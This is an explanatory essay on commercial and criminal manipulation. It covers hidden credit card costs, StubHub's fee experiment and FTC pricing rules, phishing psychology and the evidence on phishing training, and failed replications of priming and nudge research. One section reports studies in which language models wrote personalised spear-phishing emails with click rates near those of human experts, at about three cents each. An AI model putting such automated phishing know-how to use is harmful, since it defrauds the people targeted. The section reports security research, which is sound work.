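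A low introductory rate can make sense for someone who is short of money now and expects to have more later. But if banks were just serving such people, they would have no obvious reason to hide what happens when the low rate ends. Among households with the same level of education, those with higher incomes received offers with higher late fees, so the fees were not simply a response to poverty.

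Banks have a reason for restraint, since a borrower who misunderstands a card's cost may be unable to repay. Ru and Schoar tested whether this risk restrains banks by looking at states that made unemployment benefits more generous, which made lending there safer. The share of offers with low introductory rates then rose by 18.9 per cent, late fees rose by 2.7 per cent, and banks moved more of the later costs to the back pages. The changes were larger for less educated people. This looks calculated, although banks may have just tested many letters and kept the profitable ones.

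These data show what banks offered, not what people accepted or paid. Ru and Schoar cite an analysis of actual card use in which customers paid about $14 a month in fees, excluding interest. Those fees fell by about three-quarters over four years, so cardholders do learn to avoid them, but slowly enough for a bank to earn a good deal first.

Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025), in *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, report that American retailers' own credit cards account for 17 per cent of the balances in the sample studied but 45 per cent of the missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. At several large retailers, direct revenue from card partnerships exceeds the company's operating income.

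### Weaknesses and tastes

In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that such cases are a normal product of free markets. They use "phishing" for any attempt to get people to do what serves the "phisherman" rather than themselves. If a weakness can yield a profit, some firm will find it, and firms that hold back will lose business to those that don't. Washington Monthly's *The Invisible Scam* (2015) describes the book as a warning about market pressures and not "a morality tale about unscrupulous actors". The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar had made a similar point about market pressure in 1999. According to the book, as quoted in the Cato Institute's review, advertisers can use statistical tests to see what works. StubHub used such a test to choose between two ways of showing a price.

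One of the first examples in Akerlof and Shiller's book is Cinnabon, a chain that tempts passers-by with the smell of its iced cinnamon rolls. The economist Arnold Kling, whose review Econlib (2015) quotes, does not see the mistake: "Nobody confuses iced cinnamon rolls with kale salad." People know roughly what they are buying, so a critic who calls the purchase a weakness may just disapprove of their taste. Sarah Skwire makes the same objection. According to The New York Review of Books, Akerlof and Shiller reply that people make many bad decisions, with outcomes that no one could possibly want.

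Kling is right that temptation alone doesn't show an error. Anyone who claims that buyers are making a mistake needs evidence that they fall short of their own standard, such as the gym members' forecasts of how often they would go. StubHub's experiment provides such evidence. The company assigned visitors at random, so a taste for front-row seats should have been equally common in both groups and cannot explain why one group spent 21 per cent more.

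Buyers who see full prices from the start can compare every seat at its true cost, so their choices are better evidence of what people want. This weakens a defense StubHub could make, that everyone saw the total before paying and so those who went ahead must have wanted the ticket at that price. The evidence of error is weaker for the credit card letters because it covers what banks sent, not what customers chose.

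### Rules on up-front prices

American airlines have had to advertise fares with fees included since 2012. The FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, in force since 12 May 2025, sets a similar requirement for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. A hotel that charges $199 a night plus a mandatory $39 resort fee must advertise $238. Sellers can leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras at first, but must disclose them before asking for payment. The total price must also stand out more than any other price shown, except the final amount due.

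The FTC first proposed a rule covering fees across the economy. It then narrowed the rule to ticketing and lodging and approved it 4–1, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging*. Some states have stricter or broader laws, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *StubHub Gets Ticketed by the FTC* notes.

In April 2026, StubHub agreed to pay $10 million to settle FTC charges that it had advertised tickets without their full price in the first days of the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026) reports that the agency's chair accused the company of choosing to "slow-walk compliance". The refunds go to people who bought tickets between 12 and 14 May 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to Pay $10 Million for Failing to Disclose Full Price of Tickets* (2026). Hypebot's *StubHub to Refund $10M After FTC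 Deceptive Pricing Charges* prints a press statement in which StubHub said that it had long supported full up-front prices, that the problem affected some listings on only three days, and that it strongly disagreed with the FTC's view of the case.

Before its rule took effect, the FTC predicted that it would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year of searching for total prices, worth more than $11 billion over a decade. Spending might also change. If showing fees late raises spending by 21 per cent, as in StubHub's 2015 experiment, showing full prices from the start should lower it by roughly 17 per cent, since 1 ÷ 1.21 is 0.83. The effect may differ across the whole market, because StubHub tested the change on only one site, for part of its audience. When all sites have to show full prices, buyers can no longer find a ticket elsewhere that merely looks cheaper, and resellers may adjust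 their prices.

A rule that applies to every seller also removes the honest seller's disadvantage, because rivals can no longer look cheaper by leaving a compulsory fee out of the advertised price. It does much less about charges that a careful customer can avoid. A hotel may still advertise an $80 room and earn another $40 from a guest who forgets about parking and telephone charges, as long as those services are optional and the hotel discloses each charge before asking for payment.

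## Phishing messages and training against them

In phishing, a criminal pretends to be someone the victim trusts, usually by email, to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. This is the usual meaning of the word, which is narrower than Akerlof and Shiller's. Unlike a customer of a ticket site that shows its fee late, who still gets the ticket, the victim gets nothing in return, so the fraud has to succeed before the victim checks.

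### Cues that usually deserve trust

Most phishing messages rely on cues that people have good reasons to follow.

| Cue | Why people normally follow it | How a fraudster uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Banks, managers and police officers usually have a reason for what they ask | Claims an office or rank |
| Urgency | Many deadlines are real, and missing them is costly | Leaves no time to check |
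| Scarcity | Good offers do run out | Makes an offer seem about to disappear |
| Familiarity | Most messages from known people, or about matters already under way, are genuine | Uses details of the victim's life or work |

Some of the best descriptions of these cues at work come from the BBC series *The Real Hustle*, in which Paul Wilson and two colleagues played common scams on members of the public in front of hidden cameras, then gave the money back. Stajano and Wilson (2009) draw seven principles from the series in *Understanding scam victims*. They argue that people obey recognised authorities, reason less when they have to decide quickly, and overlook almost everything except what they want at that moment. The other four concern following the crowd, the victim's own dishonesty, false appearances, and need or greed.

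In one scam, a man came to a house to buy a cheap car and handed over his money. Wilson then burst in, posing as a police officer who had come to arrest the seller, and threatened to arrest the buyer too if he left his seat. The buyer stayed seated for more than 20 minutes while the hustlers drove away with the car and the cash. Exploiting his habit of obeying the police was much easier than forcing him to stay would have been.

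Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that the series was not a controlled experiment. Television producers also favour scams that work. When one woman refused to give her details to a fake recruitment agency, the producer left her out of the programme. The series therefore provides good evidence of how scams work, but little evidence of how often they succeed.

Stajano and Wilson see phishing as the clearest case of obedience to authority in computing, and they are reluctant to blame the victims. A bank's security department may tell customers never to follow links in emails while its marketing department sends them emails full of links. Clicking on the bank's genuine links teaches customers a habit that criminals can exploit.

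Phishing researchers often use the heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed around 1980 to explain persuasion, to describe how people judge phishing messages. People process a message heuristically when they judge it by a simple cue, such as the sender's name, and systematically when they examine what it says and whether it makes sense. They stop examining it once they feel as confident as they think they need to be. A familiar logo makes them confident sooner, and a full inbox lowers the confidence they require. Arun Vishwanath, Brynne Harrison and Yu Jie Ng (2018) added habit to this explanation, because people who open and answer email automatically may click without judging the message at all.

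### Hurry, distraction and belief

If checking takes effort, hurry and distraction should prevent it. The classic evidence comes from *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), as described by Marsh and Yang (2017). Participants acted as judges and read robbery reports in which true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime seem worse in one report, for example by giving the robber a gun, and less serious in the other. While reading, half the participants also had to watch for the number 5 among digits moving across the screen.

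Read the Sequences, an online edition of essays on reasoning, reports that undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. They had apparently taken the statements into account even though red print marked them as false. In a third experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a college student.

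Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people initially believe whatever they understand, and that rejecting it is a separate step, which a distraction can interrupt. If so, fraudsters could benefit from distracting their targets. But when Gilbert's participants read about a robbery, they could tell whether the robber had a gun only by remembering the colour of the text. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann (2009) point out that most of the evidence for the theory involves invented facts of this kind. In their own experiments, people who already knew something about the subject rejected false statements quickly, even with a second task to do.

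Distraction may also impair memory for both "true" and "false" labels. Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder (2019) found that a second task made people worse at remembering that a statement had been marked true. If only disbelief took effort, as the theory holds, distracted readers should have had no trouble with the true statements.

A hurried reader can still reject a message that conflicts with something they know. Someone who has no account at a bank will probably see through a warning about one, however busy they are. A customer of the bank has to notice a wrong web address or ring the bank to detect the fraud, and may well do neither when hurried. Fraud can therefore work on people who don't believe everything they read, as long as the message fits what they already expect.

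### Which messages people click on

Experiments that compare the principles of influence do not clearly show which is most effective. Marcus Butavicius and colleagues (2015) asked people how safe it was to click on links in genuine and fraudulent emails. Appeals to authority misled them more than appeals to scarcity or to what other people were doing. However, participants were only giving opinions in a study about email, and people may act differently at work.

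Ryan Wright and colleagues (2014) sent simulated phishing messages to more than 2,600 people. Recipients were more likely to fall for messages that left them feeling free to choose, and less likely to fall for messages that referred to a shared past that had never happened. Daniela Oliveira and colleagues (2017) sent 158 internet users a simulated phishing message every day for three weeks, and 43 per cent fell for at least one. Younger people were most susceptible to messages that used scarcity, and older people to messages that used reciprocation, the wish to return a favour.

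A much larger set of click rates comes from UC San Diego Health, which sent ten simulated phishing messages to its staff over eight months in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the responses of 19,789 employees.

| Subject of the message | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login | 1.9% |
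| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared documents (three messages) | 9.0% to 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The message about a suspended account claimed to come from a security team and reported suspicious activity, so it had both authority and urgency. Hardly anyone fell for it, perhaps because staff had seen too many like it. A message about a change to the vacation policy also draws on an employer's authority, but it is ordinary at work and people want to know about it. The hospital was not testing principles of influence, and its messages differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from the table which cue made the difference. The results do suggest that a phishing message can work without alarming people, and in Luguri and Strahilevitz's work on dark patterns, urgency even backfired.

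### Emails written by language models

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. It exploits familiarity better than a mass mailing can, but it used to require a person to research each victim. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, the systems behind chatbots, could take over the work. They divided 101 participants into four groups.

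| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Personalised by human experts | 54% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind a result of 54 per cent could easily be 20 points higher or lower, so AI may have done somewhat better or worse than the experts. The gap between personalised and ordinary emails is too large to attribute to the small group sizes. The first version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), describes the results as a significant improvement on the previous year's. In an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, emails written by the language model GPT-4 had click rates of up to 44 per cent, compared with up to 79 per cent for emails written by people using psychological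 techniques.

In a far larger experiment, people still clearly outperformed language models at phishing. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated messages to more than 7,700 addresses at a university as part of its security training.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
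| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper itself gives 10.0 per cent for the third row, because it divides those clicks by the number of emails sent.)

Generic messages drew similar click rates whether a person or an AI wrote them. Personalisation by AI more than doubled the click rate, and personalisation by a person raised it about sixfold. People did better partly because Czybik and colleagues deliberately used modest, freely available models with little tuning, and they expect better models to narrow the gap. Writing 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, while each automated email cost about three cents, so a criminal can make up for a lower click rate by sending more automated emails.

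People with a lot of information about them online clicked the least. When the models had more material, their emails kept fewer specific details and were less accurate. People with prominent public profiles may also be warier, although they were not significantly harder to fool with generic messages.

Recipients of the personalised AI emails who answered a survey said they had found the message plausible and had felt little pressure to click. Only 19 people completed the survey, across all types of email, so this is a hint at most. It does fit the click rates from San Diego, where familiar workplace matters did better than alarms. (Chatbots can also influence people over a whole conversation, which raises different problems.)

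### Training in San Diego and elsewhere

Many employers respond to phishing by sending their staff simulated messages and showing a training page to anyone who clicks. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its employees to five groups to test whether this works. In four groups, people who clicked saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and each was either general or about the message that had fooled them. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

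Across the ten messages, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates varied much more between messages, from about 2 to 31 per cent. Staff also took a compulsory annual security course, but those who had just completed it did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

The training had little chance to work. Only people who clicked received it, typically about a tenth of the staff in a given month. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training as a busy organisation delivers it, and an attentive person may learn much more.

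People who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later phishing message than people who received one but left it unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this does not fully explain the difference, because people who finished the page of advice showed no such benefit. But answering every question takes more commitment than scrolling to a button, so the people who finished the exercise may have differed from those who finished the page.

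An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), was more discouraging. It followed about 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and gave a training page to half of them. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the other half. A later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that delayed training worked as well as immediate training and that rewards didn't help. Interviews suggested that the training could make employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, training in that trial reduced clicks slightly. Emails that only warned people of the consequences of failing again did too, so the benefit may come from being reminded that phishing exists.

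Even a real reduction in clicks protects an organisation less than it seems to. If each of *n* people independently clicks with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a criminal writes to 50 employees who each have a 10 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 per cent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 per cent, the chance of at least one click falls only to 98.7 per cent. This is why Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting what an intruder can reach from any single account.

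### Knowing about a bias

Training against biases has worked better when people gave it their attention. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had participants watch a video of about 30 minutes or play a computer game for about an hour. In one experiment the training covered anchoring, judging by representativeness, and assuming that other people think as one does. In the other it covered looking for evidence that confirms one's beliefs, explaining behaviour by character while overlooking circumstances, and believing oneself less biased than other people.

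The videos explained each bias and ways to counter it, such as considering alternative explanations. The games also made players commit the biases and gave them feedback. Games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two or three months later. Videos reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times. People improved even on types of problem that the training had not covered.

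Better scores on a bias test may not mean better decisions, so *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019) examined a decision that students didn't connect with their training. The 290 graduate students worked on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, some before their training session and some after it. Those who had already been trained were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior option, which fitted their initial hypothesis.

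These students knew they had a problem to solve and had time to think about it, but phishing victims get no warning. Much of the difficulty, as in the bat-and-ball problem, is noticing that there is anything to doubt, and a message about the dress code gives people little reason to doubt it.

Unlike a business case, a fraudster can also adapt to what people have learned. In Las Vegas, a driver refused to let Wilson park his car because another false valet had robbed him before. Wilson told the driver to park at the front, where he could watch the car, and then asked for the keys. The driver handed them over and went in to dinner. Stajano also received an email from a supposed Nigerian fraud squad that offered compensation to victims of earlier Nigerian frauds.

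People may ignore good advice because they think it is meant for someone else. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements featuring real experts from those featuring people who only looked authoritative. The students then found the false authorities less persuasive and the real experts more so, which is a better result than general distrust. But students tended to think they were harder to fool than other people. In the last experiment, the lesson worked much better when the researchers showed students that they had just fallen for a false authority themselves than when they told them that everyone is vulnerable.

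The San Diego trial suggests that the moment after someone clicks on a simulated phishing link is not a good time to teach them, although Sagarin's results imply that it should be, since the click is the same sort of demonstration. This is perhaps because most staff closed the page before they had taken it in. Being fooled once may make people willing to learn, but they still have to spend some time learning. Sagarin's students were rating advertisements for a study and had no work waiting for them.

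### Checks that need no suspicion

Some protections work even when the victim believes the message. A password manager stores each password with its site's address and won't fill it in at any other address, even if the page looks right. A physical security key, a small device that confirms a login, also works only at the genuine address. Ho and colleagues think employers would probably benefit more from such measures than from training.

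Kurt Thomas and Angelika Moscicki of Google (2019) published figures on how well different checks stopped criminals from taking over accounts.

| Extra check at login | Mass phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Confirmation on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% |

A code sent by text message still relies on some vigilance, since a fraudster can persuade the victim to pass it on, whereas the key leaves the victim with nothing to pass on. No training trial described here came near these figures, although they can't be compared directly with the 1.7 points from San Diego, which measure clicks rather than stolen accounts. The checks protect only the login, however, and don't help someone who is tricked into sending money from their own account.

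For payments, the nearest equivalent is confirmation through a second channel that the fraudster does not control. Early episodes of *The Real Hustle* advised people to ring the number on a police officer's badge, but the number on a false badge might belong to an accomplice. Later episodes told them to look up the station's number themselves. A company can make this a rule, for example by requiring staff to ring a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details. If the rule covers every change, the check does not depend on anyone becoming suspicious.

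People bypass such rules when they find them inconvenient. Stajano's university department once blocked remote logins for users who had not listed where they would connect from, so some users listed practically the whole internet.

A delay directly counters urgency. Britain's Consumer Credit Act 1974 gives people several days to cancel certain agreements signed at home. Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have good grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the victim time to calm down or mention the payment to a friend. The case for such delays rests more on how scams work than on measured results, and they also hold up genuine payments. They should help most against frauds that depend on one hurried decision. Stajano and Wilson note that criminals usually run a scam with a fake lottery ticket over days or weeks, adding new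 proof at each meeting. A victim who has trusted someone for that long may just wait for the payment to go through.

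## Subliminal advertising, priming and exaggerated claims

A subliminal message appears too briefly or too faintly for people to notice. Since the 1950s, some advertisers have hoped that people would act on such messages anyway. Subliminal advertising is the best-known idea for bypassing a person's judgment, but it has mostly failed. Many later claims that incidental words and pictures change people's behavior have mostly failed too. The process that made those claims seem well supported can also exaggerate real effects.

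### Popcorn in Fort Lee

In 1957 James Vicary, an unsuccessful American market researcher, announced that he had run a test at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" on the screen for 1/3,000 of a second at a time during the film *Picnic*. According to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, Vicary claimed that sales rose by 57.5 per cent for popcorn and 18.1 per cent for Coca-Cola. He was offering his services to large companies as a paid consultant at the time, and he gave the press no verifiable data.

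Other researchers tried and failed to replicate the result. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) reports that Vicary told *Advertising Age* in 1962 that his data were "too small to be meaningful". According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he also called the experiment "a gimmick", but the confession attracted far less attention than the claim. Within months of his original announcement, a survey found that 41 per cent of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising. By the 1980s more than 80 per cent had, and roughly 70 per cent of those thought it increased sales.

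### Iced tea for thirsty people

*Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006) tested a more modest version of the idea. While participants did a visual task, a computer flashed "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, 25 times. For a control group, it flashed a meaningless string of letters instead. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The subliminal brand name made people more likely to choose the tea, but only if they were already thirsty.

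Even if this result is right, it is of little use to an advertiser, because the audience must already want a drink and choose one very soon. The psychologist Jeff Bowers points out, in a comment on the blog post *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan, 2017), that subliminal priming normally lasts only seconds. Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues (2013) found signs that a warning protects people from it, although the British Psychological Society notes that their participants could easily connect the warning with the choice they had to make.

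Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Some later experiments, including one in a simulated shop, again found an effect on thirsty people. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* describes two experiments. The first, with 230 people, gave some hints of an effect, and the second, with 146 people who had been made as thirsty as possible, found none. There may be a small effect under the right conditions, but nobody can yet produce it reliably, and advertisers can show people the brand name openly instead.

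### Old age in the corridor

Social priming is a broader claim. People consciously see words or pictures, which supposedly bring an idea to mind and change their behaviour without their noticing either effect. In the most famous experiment, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows (1996) had students at New York University unscramble sentences. Half the students got sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". Those students then walked down the corridor more slowly than the others.

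The reported effect was very large. Psychologists often express the difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically vary. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a *d* of 0.5 would be a gap of 7.5 points. If *d* is 0, a random member of one group has a 50 per cent chance of outscoring a random member of the other. For the higher-scoring group, this chance rises to about 64 per cent if *d* is 0.5 and about 76 per cent if it is 1. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives a *d* of 1.04 for Bargh's first walking experiment and 0.79 for a repeat, each with only 30 students.

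In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor, and the others took 6.39. In a second experiment with 50 students, Doyen and colleagues led half the experimenters to expect slower walking after the old-age words and half to expect faster. The experimenters also timed the students by hand.

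| Experimenter expected | Timed by | After old-age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The sensors showed students slowing down only when the experimenter expected them to. The stopwatch times matched the experimenter's expectations, whether faster or slower. Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known which students had read which words. If so, expectations can explain neither his result nor why the first Brussels experiment found no effect.

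*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of priming experiments. Of the 18 whose teams included one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded, and the average effect size across all 18 was *d* = 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average was 0.002. The original researchers may have skills that others lack, or they may have been more inclined to find what they hoped for. Either way, an effect that only they can produce is of little use to a shop trying to influence its customers.

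### How failures disappear

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results reach print and the rest stay in a drawer. Journals have long preferred statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would seldom produce. In an experiment with 15 people in each group, like Bargh's, the smallest *d* that counts as significant is

2.05 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.75

If the true effect is 0.2, an experiment of this size can reach significance in the expected direction only by overestimating the effect nearly fourfold. Averaging a hundred such experiments doesn't correct the error if only the overestimates are published.

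Failures can also be published without being presented as failures. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues published two experiments in which the old-age words slowed people only slightly (*d* of 0.25 and 0.29), and neither result was significant. According to Replication Index, they suggested that an extra task had eliminated the effect, and their paper focused on a different finding.

Kahneman featured priming in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In September 2012 he emailed the field's researchers to warn that he saw "a train wreck looming", The Scientist reported, and urged them to repeat their own experiments under stricter conditions. They never carried out the joint effort he proposed.

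Schimmack and colleagues examined 31 results from the studies behind Kahneman's chapter on priming. All 31 were positive, yet the researchers estimated that a typical study had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it reported. If every study had that chance, all 31 would succeed about once in 37 million tries (0.57³¹). It is much more likely that some failures were missing.

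Kahneman accepted the criticism in a comment under their post. He had trusted the results because so many laboratories agreed, but he now saw that perfect agreement was a warning sign, because small studies should sometimes fail even when the effect is real. He found his mistake ironic, because his first paper with Tversky was about researchers who trust small samples too much. He still thought that actions could be primed, but said the effects could not be as large or as robust as his chapter had suggested. He admitted that he was still attached to the studies and had "not unbelieved them", a phrase he took from Daniel Gilbert, who ran the experiments with the robbery reports.

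### Anchors and flags in the same laboratories

Anchoring and framing have replicated better than priming, which suggests that psychology's methods are not equally unreliable everywhere. The Many Labs projects allow a fair comparison because the same laboratories tested many effects on the same people. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 well-known effects on 6,344 participants in 36 samples. In the flag-priming test, participants estimated the time of day in photographs and then answered political questions. For some participants, two of the photographs showed an American flag. In the money-priming test, participants answered questions about society after seeing a faint picture of banknotes behind an earlier page.

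| Effect | Original *d* | *d* in Many Labs | Samples with a significant result in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Framing (disease problem) | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Money priming | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |

The original anchoring study used a different design, so its figure is only roughly comparable. Results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between participants in the United States and elsewhere. This makes the choice of participants a less plausible explanation for the priming failures.

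A larger follow-up, *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), found a limit to anchoring. In the original experiment, people predicted that a smartphone would make a larger share of its sales in the United States if it was called the P97 than if it was called the P17. When 6,826 new participants estimated the share sold in their own region, the averages were 49.9 per cent for the P97 and 49.0 per cent for the P17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the successful anchoring experiments people had to consider the number, whereas here it was only part of a name. Merely showing customers a high number is apparently not enough to shift their estimates. The project also repeated another of Tversky and Kahneman's framing problems and found an effect about half as large as the original, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

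Published findings often fail to replicate, and priming is an extreme case. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers in fields from economics to education. About half succeeded, and the typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A surprising result from a single small study is therefore likely to be much larger than the true effect, if there is one.

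### The average nudge

Researchers have had a similar dispute over nudges. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and over 440 measured effects, and found an average *d* of 0.43. They concluded that nudging works in many areas of life, but acknowledged moderate publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated the average at 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

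Unpublished studies are hard to count, so researchers who correct for publication bias look for indirect signs of them. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. If the published results scatter mostly upwards, studies with weaker results are probably missing. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found this pattern in research on messages that tell people how others behave. But small studies can also show larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as a more carefully delivered treatment, so the pattern is only indirect evidence of missing studies.

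Some nudges may work even though the average effect is near zero, as Maier and colleagues accept. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, object mainly to the expectation that nudges in general will have large, dependable effects. The label covers interventions as different as a poster on the stairs and automatic enrolment in a pension, so an average across them describes none of them well.

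Separating the types helps only if the underlying studies are sound. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which pools studies of both helpful and obstructive designs, gives a *d* of 0.58 for defaults and 0.31 for priming. Independent replications make the priming figure hard to believe, so the figure for defaults deserves little trust on its own. The evidence for defaults is stronger because it also includes records of real behaviour, such as those from the company that automatically enrolled new employees in its savings plan.

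Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the full records of two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The records covered 126 trials, including those that had failed, and some 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, which cites these figures, says that publication bias may explain much of the gap. Differences between the nudges may explain some of the rest, since academics can choose a promising setting, while government teams can often do little more than reword a letter.

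### Why 1.4 points can be worth having

A small effect on each person can still be profitable across a large audience. Suppose a company with 10 million subscribers rewords its renewal notice, and 1.4 per cent of them stay who would otherwise have left. That is 140,000 people. At $15 a month each, the new wording brings in $2.1 million a month and costs almost nothing. For an advertiser who has to pay for every viewer, the gain is

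*N* × (*p* × *v* − *c*)

where *N* is the number of people reached, *p* the extra share who buy, *v* the profit on each sale and *c* the cost of reaching one person. A tiny *p* is enough if *c* is tinier still.

Large companies can also detect effects that small ones can't. An experiment needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. That is about 87 people for a *d* of 0.43, but 10,000 for a *d* of 0.04. A corner shop has too few customers to detect the smaller effect, whereas StubHub had several million visitors in its test.

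Even if Maier and colleagues are right about the average nudge, a company that tests its nudges and keeps only the best can do considerably better. If 20 versions of a page had true effects on sales that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of them would typically raise sales by about 3.7 points. A company with enough visitors could find that version and drop the other 19.

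### Advertising matched to personality

Another way to improve on the average is to show different people different messages. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) tried this on Facebook, using the pages people had liked to estimate their personality. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, they wrote one set of advertisements for extraverts and another for introverts. Across their campaigns, advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than ones that didn't.

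The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. At that rate, a 50 per cent improvement means roughly 15 buyers per 100,000 people instead of 10. That could be worth paying for, but it is far from controlling people's decisions. Dean Eckles and colleagues (2018) pointed out that Facebook's software selects which users see an advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. The people who saw the matched and unmatched versions may therefore have differed in other ways, so the true benefit of matching is uncertain.

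Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made much bigger claims. It acquired data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, and told clients that it could target voters by personality. It worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign in 2016. There is no good evidence that it swung the election, though many people credited it with doing so after the story broke in 2018. Britain's Information Commissioner concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods, and that some of its own staff doubted their accuracy. Like Vicary, the firm was advertising itself, so its claims are poor evidence of what it could do. It did misuse personal data, whether or not this changed any votes.

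Changing votes is difficult in any case. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American elections. Their best estimate of the effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks we should expect failures like these. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) he argues that gullibility could not have survived evolution. If people believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good. People must therefore have ways of checking what they hear. They ask whether it fits what they already know, whether the arguments are good, and whether the speaker is well informed and on their side.

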